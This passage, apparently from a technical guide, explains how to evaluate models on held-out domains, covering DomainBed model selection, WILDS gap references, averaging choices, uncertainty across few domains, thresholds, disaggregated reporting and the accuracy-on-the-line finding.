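| PACS | 4 styles of picture | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7% | 77.9% (cartoons) | 97.8% (photographs) |
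| Office-Home | 4 styles of picture | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5% | 53.4% (clip art) | 77.3% (real-world photographs) |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera sites | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2% | 37.6% (site L46) | 57.9% (site L43) |
| DomainNet | 6 styles of picture | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2% | 12.8% (quick drawings) | 60.6% (photographs) |

None of the eight specialised methods beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever selection method the researchers used. With training-domain validation, the best averaged 67.2%, compared with 67.0% for plain training. Some differences on single datasets were larger. For example, blending examples across domains gained 1.5 points on Office-Home, and giving more weight to difficult domains lost 7.5 points on DomainNet.

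Plain training also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, for example by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home. This comparison is weaker because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed their result to the larger network, the altered training images and careful tuning, and, on Rotated MNIST, to more training data. They noted that some of the specialised methods might improve on plain training with the same advantages.

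Accuracy depended much more on the test domain than on the method. On VLCS, the nine methods' averages ranged from 76.7% to 78.7%, while plain training's accuracy ranged from 63.3% on LabelMe to 97.6% on Caltech101. No method reached 66% on LabelMe. A reader who saw only the VLCS average of 77.4% would expect a model to misclassify about 23% of pictures from a new collection, but the plainly trained model misclassified 37% of those from LabelMe.

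### Objections and changes to the protocol

Many researchers adopted DomainBed's protocol, and some then found gaps in it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that information about the test domain can influence the result even if nobody uses it in step 5. Researchers can narrow the range of settings beforehand to values they know work well on the test domain, and the selection that follows will still appear not to have used that domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also objected that ImageNet's labelled photographs resemble some of the test domains, a pretraining problem discussed in a later section.

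To reduce the benefit of tuning to the test domain, Yu and colleagues proposed testing every trained model on several held-out domains at once, because a setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit three. They measured the effect on DomainNet and on NICO++, a dataset of photographs grouped by conditions such as "autumn", "dim" and "water". In one half of NICO++, oracle selection raised the average accuracy by 1.26 points when they picked a setting for each test domain separately, and by 0.72 points when they used one setting for all three. Across the four groups of domains they tried, the advantage of oracle selection shrank by 35% to 79%. But holding out more domains leaves fewer for training, so they kept to one test domain on datasets with only four.

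They also cut the number of training runs for each method and test set from DomainBed's 60 to 12, by trying ten settings once each and then training twice more with the best one. The three final scores therefore show how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it depends on luck in the search for settings.

Other researchers have moved towards oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain to choose the model. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) bases its summary table of DomainBed results on this method. *Moment Alignment* (2025) also emphasises its results with test-domain selection and puts those with training-domain validation in an appendix. It argues that oracle selection is more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to use a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain.

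This is a fair description of good practice, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly remarked that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would probably start by labelling a few. But an oracle score then supports claims only about domains for which the developers will have labelled data.

*Moment Alignment* also tried only five settings for each method instead of 20, and argued that this was fair because the limit applied to every method equally. But the limit can hurt methods with more values to set more than others, because five random draws cover the possible combinations much less thoroughly. In DomainBed, plain training on photographs has four values to set, while one of the methods that align features across domains has at least nine.

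### Whether specialised methods have overtaken plain training

At least one alternative to plain training, SWAD, does better fairly consistently. Published in 2021, it averages a model's parameters over many points in a single training run. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods on five datasets in three leaderboards, one under the old protocol and two under their own, and SWAD came first in all three. On the old leaderboard, which uses scores from several sources, SWAD scored 72.9% and plain training 69.6%. In the researchers' own runs, with networks pretrained without labels, SWAD led by 3.3 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.0 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

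In the comparison with the vision transformer, no method except SWAD beat plain training by more than 0.2 points. The rankings also changed considerably between leaderboards. Fishr ranked third under the old protocol but eighth and sixth under the new one, behind plain training both times. Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining, the search and some of the test sets together, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

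Papers from 2025 and 2026 report larger gains. In *DGSAM*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a method that looks for parameters at which a small change does little harm in any single training domain. The method averaged 67.2% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, against 63.8% for plain training and 66.9% for SWAD. However, they took the figures for plain training and many other methods from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain. Accuracy still depended far more on the test domain than on the method, as its standard deviation across test domains fell only from 11.4 to 10.3 points.

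Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and each expert aligns features only across the domains it mainly serves. It averaged 66.2% accuracy on four datasets, compared with 61.9% for plain training of the same pretrained network. On PACS, adding the experts without the alignment raised accuracy from 86.2% to 89.1%, and the full method reached 90.9%. So more than half of the improvement on that dataset came from adding the experts, and the alignment contributed about 1.8 points. The best-performing version took about 12 times as long to train on PACS as a plainly trained ResNet-50.

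A method's gains over plain training can also disappear when the whole network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when the pretrained network stays fixed and only the parts added to it are trained. When the researchers trained the entire network and held out the photographs in PACS, their method scored 95.0%, plain training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest PACS domain and leave little room for improvement, so this result does not rule out a benefit on sketches or cartoons.

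The 2020 finding therefore needs correcting, but recent work has not reversed it. Other researchers have reproduced the gain from averaging parameters along a training run, and some newer methods may add a few more points. But plain training of a good pretrained network is still a strong baseline, and a paper that reports a gain over it should use the same network, amount of tuning and selection method for the baseline and the new method.

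### Common mistakes and how to recognise them

Most mistakes in a leave-one-domain-out test raise the score, but a reader can't detect them from the score alone and has to look for them in the description of the method.

- Selecting on the held-out domain without reporting it. The usual sign is that the description gives no source for the validation data, or that the reported score is the highest one reached on the test domain during training. Saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, add many more candidates than the settings do. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each.
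- Giving the new method better conditions than the baseline. A reader should be suspicious if the baseline figures come from another paper, if the number of settings tried for each method is missing, or if plain training scores well below published results for the same network and dataset.
- Narrowing the search after seeing test results. Very narrow ranges, or a different fixed setting for each held-out domain with no account of where it came from, suggest this.
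- Inventing the selection rule on the data that then serve to test it. A careful paper identifies the data on which its authors developed the rule. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* did part of this: its authors developed some elements of their rule on PACS and fixed them for 360 runs on two other datasets. They had not fixed one further element in advance, and they call the comparisons that depend on it exploratory.
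- Repeating only the last step. If the error bars come from retraining with one chosen setting, they leave out the luck of the search. DomainBed's three repeats each included a new search.
- Building several domains from the same examples. The usual version of Rotated MNIST turned the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so a model could meet a test digit in training at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided the digits among the angles instead. Matching file names or source identifiers across domains reveal the problem.
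- Treating validation data from a new source as a sure guide. Such data can differ from both the training data and the eventual conditions, and they misled the builders of one system in the section on speech recognition. A warning sign is that the ranking of the candidate models changes when the developers swap one validation domain for another.
- Using the name of one procedure for another. Song and colleagues call their selection method "leave-one-out cross-validation", but they describe training-domain validation. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes 20 splits into training and validation data, repeated three times, where DomainBed has 20 settings. Counting the training runs can help here, because an inner loop over domains needs many more than K × H × S.

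## Measuring the gap and summarising it across domains

A leave-one-domain-out test produces one score for each held-out domain. To calculate a generalisation gap, developers must choose what to compare each score with and how to combine the results, and either choice can change the conclusion.

### A harder domain or an unfamiliar one

Suppose the voice assistant correctly interprets 96% of new studio commands and 80% of telephone commands. This 16-point drop combines two effects. The model was not trained on telephone speech, and telephone speech is also harder to interpret because the line removes part of the sound. Even a model trained on plenty of telephone speech would probably make more mistakes on it than on studio recordings.

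To separate the two, the developers can train a second model with some telephone speech in its training data and test it on the same telephone commands as the first. If the second model scores 84%, then

96 − 80 = (96 − 84) + (84 − 80) = 12 + 4.

Only 4 of the 16 points are due to unfamiliarity. The other 12 remain after the model has learned from telephone speech, so the bank would gain little by collecting that much telephone speech. If the second model had scored 94%, unfamiliarity would account for 14 points and the recordings would be worth collecting. Accuracy for callers is 80% in both cases, so the bank should use that score to decide whether to launch, and use the split between unfamiliarity and the remaining points to decide how to improve the system.

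The 4 points depend on how much telephone speech the second model was trained on. With ten times as much, it might reach 88%, and the share due to unfamiliarity would double. The developers should also replace studio recordings with telephone ones instead of adding to them, so that both training sets are the same size. No speaker should appear in both the telephone training data and the telephone test data.

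### The reference comparisons in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), the collection of datasets with natural shifts, sets out five possible references for such a comparison.

| Reference | Training data | Test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New domain | New domain | Needs about as much labelled data from the new domain as the original training set contains |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and new domains | New domain | One model has to fit both, so its score may be too low |
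| Train-to-train | Original domains | Original domains | The new domain may be harder or easier |
| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | The test data differ from those of the held-out test |
| Average | Original domains | All groups, averaged, for comparison with the worst group | Groups differ in difficulty even when none is new |

The 96% in the example is a train-to-train score and the 84% is a mixed-to-test score. Koh and colleagues prefer test-to-test and mixed-to-test references because both keep the test data the same, so a gap in scores can't come from one test set being harder than another. They never had enough data for test-to-test and used mixed-to-test where they could.

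The choice of reference made a large difference when the task was to find each head of wheat in photographs of fields. Models trained on European fields had 77.1% accuracy on new pictures from the same sites and 51.2% on pictures from North America and Australia, a drop of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues also trained models with some pictures from the new regions in the training data. On a slightly altered test set from those regions, these models had 63.3% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for models trained only on Europe. The drop due to unfamiliarity was therefore about 13.7 points, roughly half the drop in the train-to-train comparison.

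The split is less clear for the Camelyon17 dataset, in which models look for tumour tissue in small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. Models trained on slides from three Dutch hospitals were 93.2% accurate on other patches from the same slides and 71.0% accurate on nine slides from a new hospital. Adding one slide from the new hospital to the training data raised accuracy on the nine slides to 82.9%. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for at least about 12 of the 22 points. The remaining 10 could reflect harder slides or the limits of learning from a single slide. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, so the 12-point gain has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

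A low score can also have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. Koh and colleagues tested models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. More data of the same kind would not have helped either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the models did worst, already made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers suspect that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

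These gaps are out of date because they were measured on standard networks from 2020. They were also not typical, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which performance hardly fell. But the references still apply to any new model.

### Micro-average, macro-average and worst-domain score

Suppose the bank is choosing between two assistants, A and B, and tests both on five channels that were in neither one's training data.

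| Channel | Test items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 6,000 | 98% | 96% |
| Headset | 2,500 | 96% | 95% |
| Car | 1,000 | 88% | 91% |
| Landline | 400 | 80% | 88% |
| Speakerphone | 100 | 55% | 78% |
| **Micro-average** | 10,000 | **95.35%** | 94.75% |
| **Macro-average** | | 83.4% | **89.6%** |
| **Worst domain** | | 55% | **78%** |

If domain *d* has n_d test items and accuracy a_d, and there are K domains, the three summaries are

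- micro-average = Σ n_d a_d / Σ n_d
- macro-average = (1/K) Σ a_d
- worst-domain score = the smallest a_d.

Model A wins the first and B wins the other two. A's lead in the micro-average comes from the two largest channels, where it gets 145 more commands right than B, though it gets 85 fewer right on the other three. A gets almost half of the speakerphone commands wrong, but these make up only 1% of the test items and hardly affect its micro-average.

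The micro-average estimates how often the assistant succeeds on a command picked at random from a pool like the test set. It is the right figure for the bank if customers use the five channels in the same proportions as in the test set, but those proportions usually reflect only which recordings were easy to get. The macro-average estimates the success rate on a channel picked at random, so it gives a speakerphone the same weight as a smartphone. Equal weights are also a choice, and are no more neutral than the weights in the micro-average.

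If the bank knows from its records the share w_d of its calls on each channel, it should use Σ w_d a_d instead. With shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, in the order of the table, A would score 87.7% and B 91.4%. A is the better choice only if speakerphones carry less than about 3.5% of calls, assuming the other four channels keep their test-set proportions relative to one another.

Real collections are often just as uneven. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combines 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources. The largest source has 43,814 recordings and the smallest has 6,110, so a micro-average would give the largest about seven times the weight of the smallest. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (Afendras and Markatou, 2016)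 weights each source by its size, because sources in practice rarely contribute equal amounts. Weighting by size suits a hospital network whose next patient is likely to come from one of its big sites, but it is a poor guide for a hospital outside the network.

An average can also hide where the held-out domains lie relative to one another. In an example that Afendras and Markatou use, three sources produce measurements with averages of −μ, 0 and μ, and the prediction for a held-out source is the mean of the other two. The prediction for the middle source is right on average, and its expected squared error is 1.05 however far apart the sources are. For either outer source, the error is 1.05 + 2.25μ², or 10.05 when μ is 2. The macro-average of the three errors is then 7.05, which is far from all of them. A good score on one held-out domain may only mean that the domain lies between the training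 domains.

The same choice of weights arises when averaging over classes. In the *WILDS* data on wild animals, the share of photographs that the models classified correctly fell only from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones. The F1 score averaged over species, which counts a rare animal as much as a common one, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Part of the difference may come from the mix of pictures, because cameras differ in which species pass them and in how many of their pictures are empty. But the accuracy figures alone would have badly misled ecologists who want to count rare animals.

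Reporting the worst-domain score protects users of a small domain, but the score depends entirely on one result, often the noisiest. It also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly due to bad luck. If ten domains all have a true accuracy of 80% and the developers test 100 items from each, the lowest measured score will be about 74% on average.

With thousands of small domains, the minimum accuracy is useless, because the model will score zero by chance on some users with only a handful of test items. For a dataset of product reviews, Koh and colleagues therefore used the tenth percentile, the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds for 90% of reviewers. It was 53.8%, while average accuracy was 71.9%. Some people's star ratings are apparently harder to predict from their words. Unfamiliarity does not explain the difference, since results for low-scoring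 reviewers were similar whether or not the reviewers were new to the model.

Some papers, including the one by Song and colleagues, report the standard deviation across domains beside the average. It is 17.4 points for A and 7.2 for B. The standard deviation is a useful warning sign, but unusually good results can raise it as well as unusually bad ones. If A improved from 98% to 100% on smartphones and stayed the same everywhere else, its standard deviation would rise.

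### How uncertain the summaries are

Model A's micro-average has a standard error of about 0.2 points, by the formula from the first section. This margin applies to other calls through the same five channels in the same proportions. The macro-average has a larger standard error, 1.1 points, because just 100 speakerphone commands determine a fifth of it.

The bank may instead want to know how A would do on untested channels. The five channels then count as a sample of five, however many commands each contributed. The standard error of the macro-average is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5, which is 17.4 / 2.24, or about 7.8 points. The usual 95% interval for five observations runs from 62% to 105%. The upper end is impossible, which shows that five domains are too few for this method to give a trustworthy interval.

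The comparison between the models is similarly uncertain. B's macro-average is 6.2 points higher than A's, but the standard error of that difference over channels is 4.6 points, so results from five channels are not enough to conclude that B would be better on average over new channels. B is clearly better on speakerphones, where it leads by 23 points with a standard error of 6.5.

Even the figure of 7.8 assumes that the five channels are a random sample of all those that matter, which they rarely are. Developers who can't defend this assumption should report the five results separately and make no numerical claim about a sixth channel.

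Published error bars rarely include the uncertainty that comes from testing on only a few domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's error bars, for example, cover repeats of the study on the same domains. If the four picture styles in PACS are a sample of possible styles, plain training's average of 85.7% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. This is far larger than most differences between methods. However, a comparison of two methods on the same four styles is more precise than either average, because both are tested on the same easy and hard styles.

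Researchers who test language models have a similar problem when many questions are about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. If s_i,c is the score on item *i* in cluster *c*, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the number of items, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄).

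The added term is large when items in the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together. With the channels as clusters, the standard error of A's micro-average rises from 0.2 to 1.9 points. But the formula needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and gives a false positive rate of 8% to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%, for 11 to 20 clusters. With five domains, even 1.9 points is probably an underestimate.

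Another method is the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, redraws whole clusters instead of single items. This is correct for grouped data, but it can't make up for having too few domains. With five channels, about a third of the redrawn sets would contain no speakerphone calls.

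*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using standard confidence intervals on small or clustered test sets and proposes a Bayesian model instead. The model draws each domain's accuracy from a beta distribution around an overall accuracy θ, and a second parameter controls how widely those accuracies spread around θ. The resulting interval cannot exceed 100%, but with few domains it depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about that spread.

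### Why the folds are not independent

So far, A and B have been finished models, each tested on five channels. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the five scores come from five models trained on largely the same data. The model trained without smartphones and the model trained without headsets share three of their four training channels. If those three contain no strong regional accents, both models will probably fail on such accents. Each channel also serves as test data once and as training data four times, so an unusual channel can affect all five scores.

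Afendras and Markatou derive the variance of a similar estimate, and their formula has separate covariance terms for these links, one for two sources tested with the same trained rule and one for data used to test one rule and train another. A simpler model, which *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses for ordinary cross-validation, gives every pair of scores the same correlation ρ. If each score has variance σ², the variance of their mean is

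(σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With independent scores, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/K. With five scores and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, so the five scores give about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The analyst's estimate of σ² is also too small, because it is calculated from the differences between scores, which don't change when all the scores rise or fall together. If A's five results had come from such a test, the true standard error would be about 13.8 points, not 7.8. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* cautions that one value of ρ can't fully describe how the folds depend on each other.

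The developers can't get ρ from their results either. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimate of this variance from a single round of cross-validation is unbiased for all data. The paper avoids the problem by repeating the whole procedure with new random splits. That works for random folds, but a leave-one-domain-out test uses the same domains in every repeat. Repeating it shows how much the results vary by chance in training and tuning, but not how they would vary on other domains.

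The same mistake is common with AUC. Dividing the variance of the K per-fold AUCs by K treats the folds as independent. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) calls this assumption wrong.

The folds can also differ in how much training data they leave. If the training recordings come in the same proportions as the test items in the table, holding out smartphones removes 60% of the data and holding out speakerphones removes 1%. The model tested on smartphones then has a disadvantage unrelated to the channel. Developers can check for this by cutting every training set to the size of the smallest.

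Even so, the test is not misleading on average. Leinonen and colleagues used four kinds of model to compare cross-validation estimates with performance on sources outside the data. Randomly divided folds consistently gave estimates that were too high, whether the data came from one source or several. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias but more variation. A developer who has to choose should prefer leaving out sources, since more data from the same sources will not remove the bias of random folds.

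### Thresholds and pooled scores

As the first section showed, a detector can keep its AUC in a new domain while its fixed threshold stops working. There may even be no threshold that works in both domains. Suppose a command detector scores two commands at 0.9 and 0.8 on a smartphone, and two other sounds at 0.6 and 0.5. Over a landline, it scores the commands at 0.4 and 0.3 and the other sounds at 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is a perfect 1.0 on each channel.

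But a threshold of 0.7, which suits smartphones, rejects every landline command, and a threshold of 0.25, which suits the landline, accepts every stray noise on a smartphone. No single threshold gets more than six of the eight sounds right. The pooled AUC, calculated over both channels together, does reflect the problem. It is 0.75, because a command scores above a sound that isn't a command in 12 of the 16 possible pairs.

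Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose nine out of ten smartphone sounds are commands, but only one out of ten landline sounds is. A detector gives every smartphone sound a high score and every landline sound a low one, but ranks sounds at random within each channel. Its AUC is 0.5 on each channel and 0.90 when they are pooled, because it has learned to recognise the channel, much as the pneumonia classifier in the first section recognised the hospital. A pooled AUC well above the per-domain ones is therefore a sign of a shortcut. If it is well below them, that suggests scores from different domains are not comparable. Pooled equal error rates have the same weakness, which matters for deepfake detectors.

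Testing the threshold along with the model is safer. The developers choose the threshold on validation data from the training domains, keep it fixed, and report the share of commands missed and the share of other sounds accepted in each held-out domain. If they expect to have some labelled landline calls before launch, they can also report the results after resetting the threshold on a few of them. Those results describe a system adapted to the landline, so the developers should report the fixed-threshold results alongside them.

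### One score or many

There are still good reasons to want a single score. Someone who has to choose one model out of twenty needs a ranking, which a table of twenty models by five domains does not provide. The average over all items is also the least noisy figure. A's accuracy on speakerphones could easily be 10 points higher or lower than the measured 55%, while its micro-average is accurate to within half a point for the same mix of calls. If the bank knows its mix of calls and mistakes are about equally harmful in every domain, it should maximise the weighted average. Rankings on one dataset also often hold on another, as the next section explains.

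Breaking results down by domain also increases the risk of false positives. If two equally good models are compared on five domains at the usual 5% level, there is about a 23% chance that at least one difference will look significant. *evalci* runs every comparison between models and corrects for the number of comparisons, so that users can't pick out the striking ones.

The best-known argument for reporting results in detail is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023). They accept that aggregate scores make systems easy to compare, but object that they make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. Their example is a system that told men's faces from women's with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Because the aggregate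 score depends partly on which faces are in the test set, retesting the system on light-skinned faces only would make its accuracy jump, even though the system had not changed.

Their other examples concern how tasks are weighted in an average and which failures it hides. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, combined them into one score in which a task about sports counted as much as one about cause and effect. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, but the missed cancers are a reason to use both.

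Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by features that might affect performance, explaining how any average was calculated, and designing tests so that those features vary systematically. They also want researchers to publish the result for every test item so that others can calculate new breakdowns. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They acknowledge that labelling the items takes work, that privacy sometimes prevents publication, and that small subsets produce chance findings. To address chance findings, they suggest using larger and more varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features in advance.

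In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that the choices made in designing a breakdown affect its results, and ask evaluators to document their reasons for those choices. If the bank's developers merged landlines and speakerphones into one "fixed lines" category, A's worst score would rise from 55% to 75% without any improvement in the model. *Rigor in AI* (2025) therefore pairs disaggregated results with preregistration, in which researchers write down what they will measure and report before they see any results.

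The two sides disagree less than it seems. A single score works for ranking models when everyone accepts the weights, but the bank can't use it to decide which channels to launch on. For a handful of domains, the full table takes only a few lines, so there is little reason to omit it. For thousands of users, a plot of the distribution and a file of item-level results serve the same purpose.

### A reporting template

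*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that documentation of an AI evaluation include baselines with guidance on interpreting them, conclusions tied to criteria the evaluators set beforehand, and a statement of what the results can't be compared with. The template below includes these items for a held-out test, with entries for model A. In this example, the bank's criterion is at least 85% accuracy on a channel.

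| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant understands commands over channels that were not in its training data |
| Held-out domains | Five channels, chosen before training because labelled recordings existed |
| Model selection | 20 settings, compared on studio validation data; no held-out data used for settings or thresholds |
| Result in each domain | Smartphone 98% of 6,000 items, headset 96% of 2,500, car 88% of 1,000, landline 80% of 400, speakerphone 55% of 100 |
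| References | 96% on new studio recordings; 84% on landlines for the same kind of model trained with landline speech; none yet for the other channels |
| Errors at the fixed threshold | Commands missed and other sounds accepted, listed for each channel |
| Summaries and their weights | 95.35% weighted by test items, 83.4% with equal weights, 55% on the worst channel |
| Uncertainty | Micro-average: 0.2 points over items. Macro-average: 1.1 points over items, 7.8 over channels if they are a random sample. Variation between training runs: not measured |
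| Item-level results | A file with the channel, speaker, correct command and output for every item |
| Limits | One language and no calls from outdoors; not comparable with tests that use other commands |
| Conclusion | Launch on smartphones, headsets and in cars; collect more speakerphone recordings before deciding about that channel |

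## Whether the ordinary test score predicts performance elsewhere

Suppose the bank has scores for ten voice assistants on studio recordings and wants to know which will do best over the telephone. If the ranking carries over, it can pick the one with the best studio score. Rankings do carry over for many image classifiers, and a straight line often relates their scores on familiar data to their scores on new data. But all the models can still lose a lot of accuracy on the new data, and in some cases the models that scored higher on familiar data do worse.

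### The same ranking at a lower level

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of the most widely used image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they took 2,000 new pictures from the original source. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Existing models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

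| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Choosing PNASNet for its original score would have yielded one of the three best models on the new pictures, but its accuracy there was almost 11 points below the original 83%. Similarly, the bank may be able to use the studio ranking to choose which assistant to buy, but not to judge whether that assistant is good enough to launch.

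Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did, which suggests that overfitting to the original pictures didn't cause the losses. Researchers had been tuning models on the original test sets for almost ten years, so overfitting should have hurt the newest models most. Instead, each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. The losses were also too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error was about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder for the models. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

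### The fitted line and effective robustness

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested for the same pattern under larger changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. Its title has since become the name for the finding that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together along a near-straight line.

The line is straighter after a transformation. On the plain percentage scale, Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 is

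new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%,

which predicts a negative score for any model below 43% on the original test. The probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, avoids this by stretching the ends of the scale. It converts a percentage into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. So 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, and a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84.1%.

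On this scale, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet pictures (R² = 0.996). The fit was almost as good (R² = 0.984) for satellite images from later years, with each model scored on its worst region of the world. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

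A model above the line does better on new data than its ordinary score predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the vertical distance from the line effective robustness. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but only because it started from a much higher score. If β(x) is the new accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, then

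effective robustness = new accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

The ImageNet table is enough for a rough calculation, although a proper fit would use all the standard models. On the probit scale, AlexNet's two scores are 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's are 0.782 and 0.440. The line through these two points is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.955 × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.307.

PNASNet's original score of 82.9% is 0.950 on this scale. The line therefore predicts 0.955 × 0.950 − 0.307 = 0.600, which converts back to 72.6%. PNASNet actually scored 72.2% on the new pictures, so its effective robustness is −0.4 points. Its score fell by 10.7 points, about as much as expected for any model with its original score.

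Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used techniques meant to make them robust. Few of these techniques raised a model's accuracy on unaltered photographs from new sources above what its ordinary test score predicted. Training on much more data sometimes did, by about one or two points for the best of the more accurate models, but one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its prediction. Robustness to artificial noise and blur was also a poor guide to how far a model's accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures exceeded its prediction, with a correlation of 0.24 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none).

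A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on new data than it was before, because a technique can lower both scores and leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in new-data accuracy that a technique produces. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to a picture averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames. Their average relative robustness on the same test was −8.5 points, so users would have been better off with the ordinary versions.

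The line also can't replace a first test in the new domain, because fitting it takes labelled data from that domain. If the bank has already tested nine assistants over the telephone, it can estimate the tenth one's telephone score from its studio score. Before it has tested any over the telephone, the bank doesn't know the line's slope or height, or whether the scores follow a line at all.

### Why a line appears, and when it should not

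Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model of the data. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centre yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In the new domain, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

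Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so the last term is close to zero, at a size of about 1/√d. Dropping it leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Because the classes have moved closer together or become noisier, every model's performance falls in proportion.

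This works only if the change has nothing to do with what the models learned. A change that reverses a shortcut doesn't meet this condition, because the models learned to rely on that shortcut in training, some more than others. The last term is then large and differs between models, so the points can stop falling on a line, or the line can slope downwards. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who chooses the change after seeing the models.

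"Accuracy on the Line" also reports exceptions to the correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on new data. On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. The correlation was also weak when simple noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, which agrees with the paper's theory.

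### When better at home means worse elsewhere

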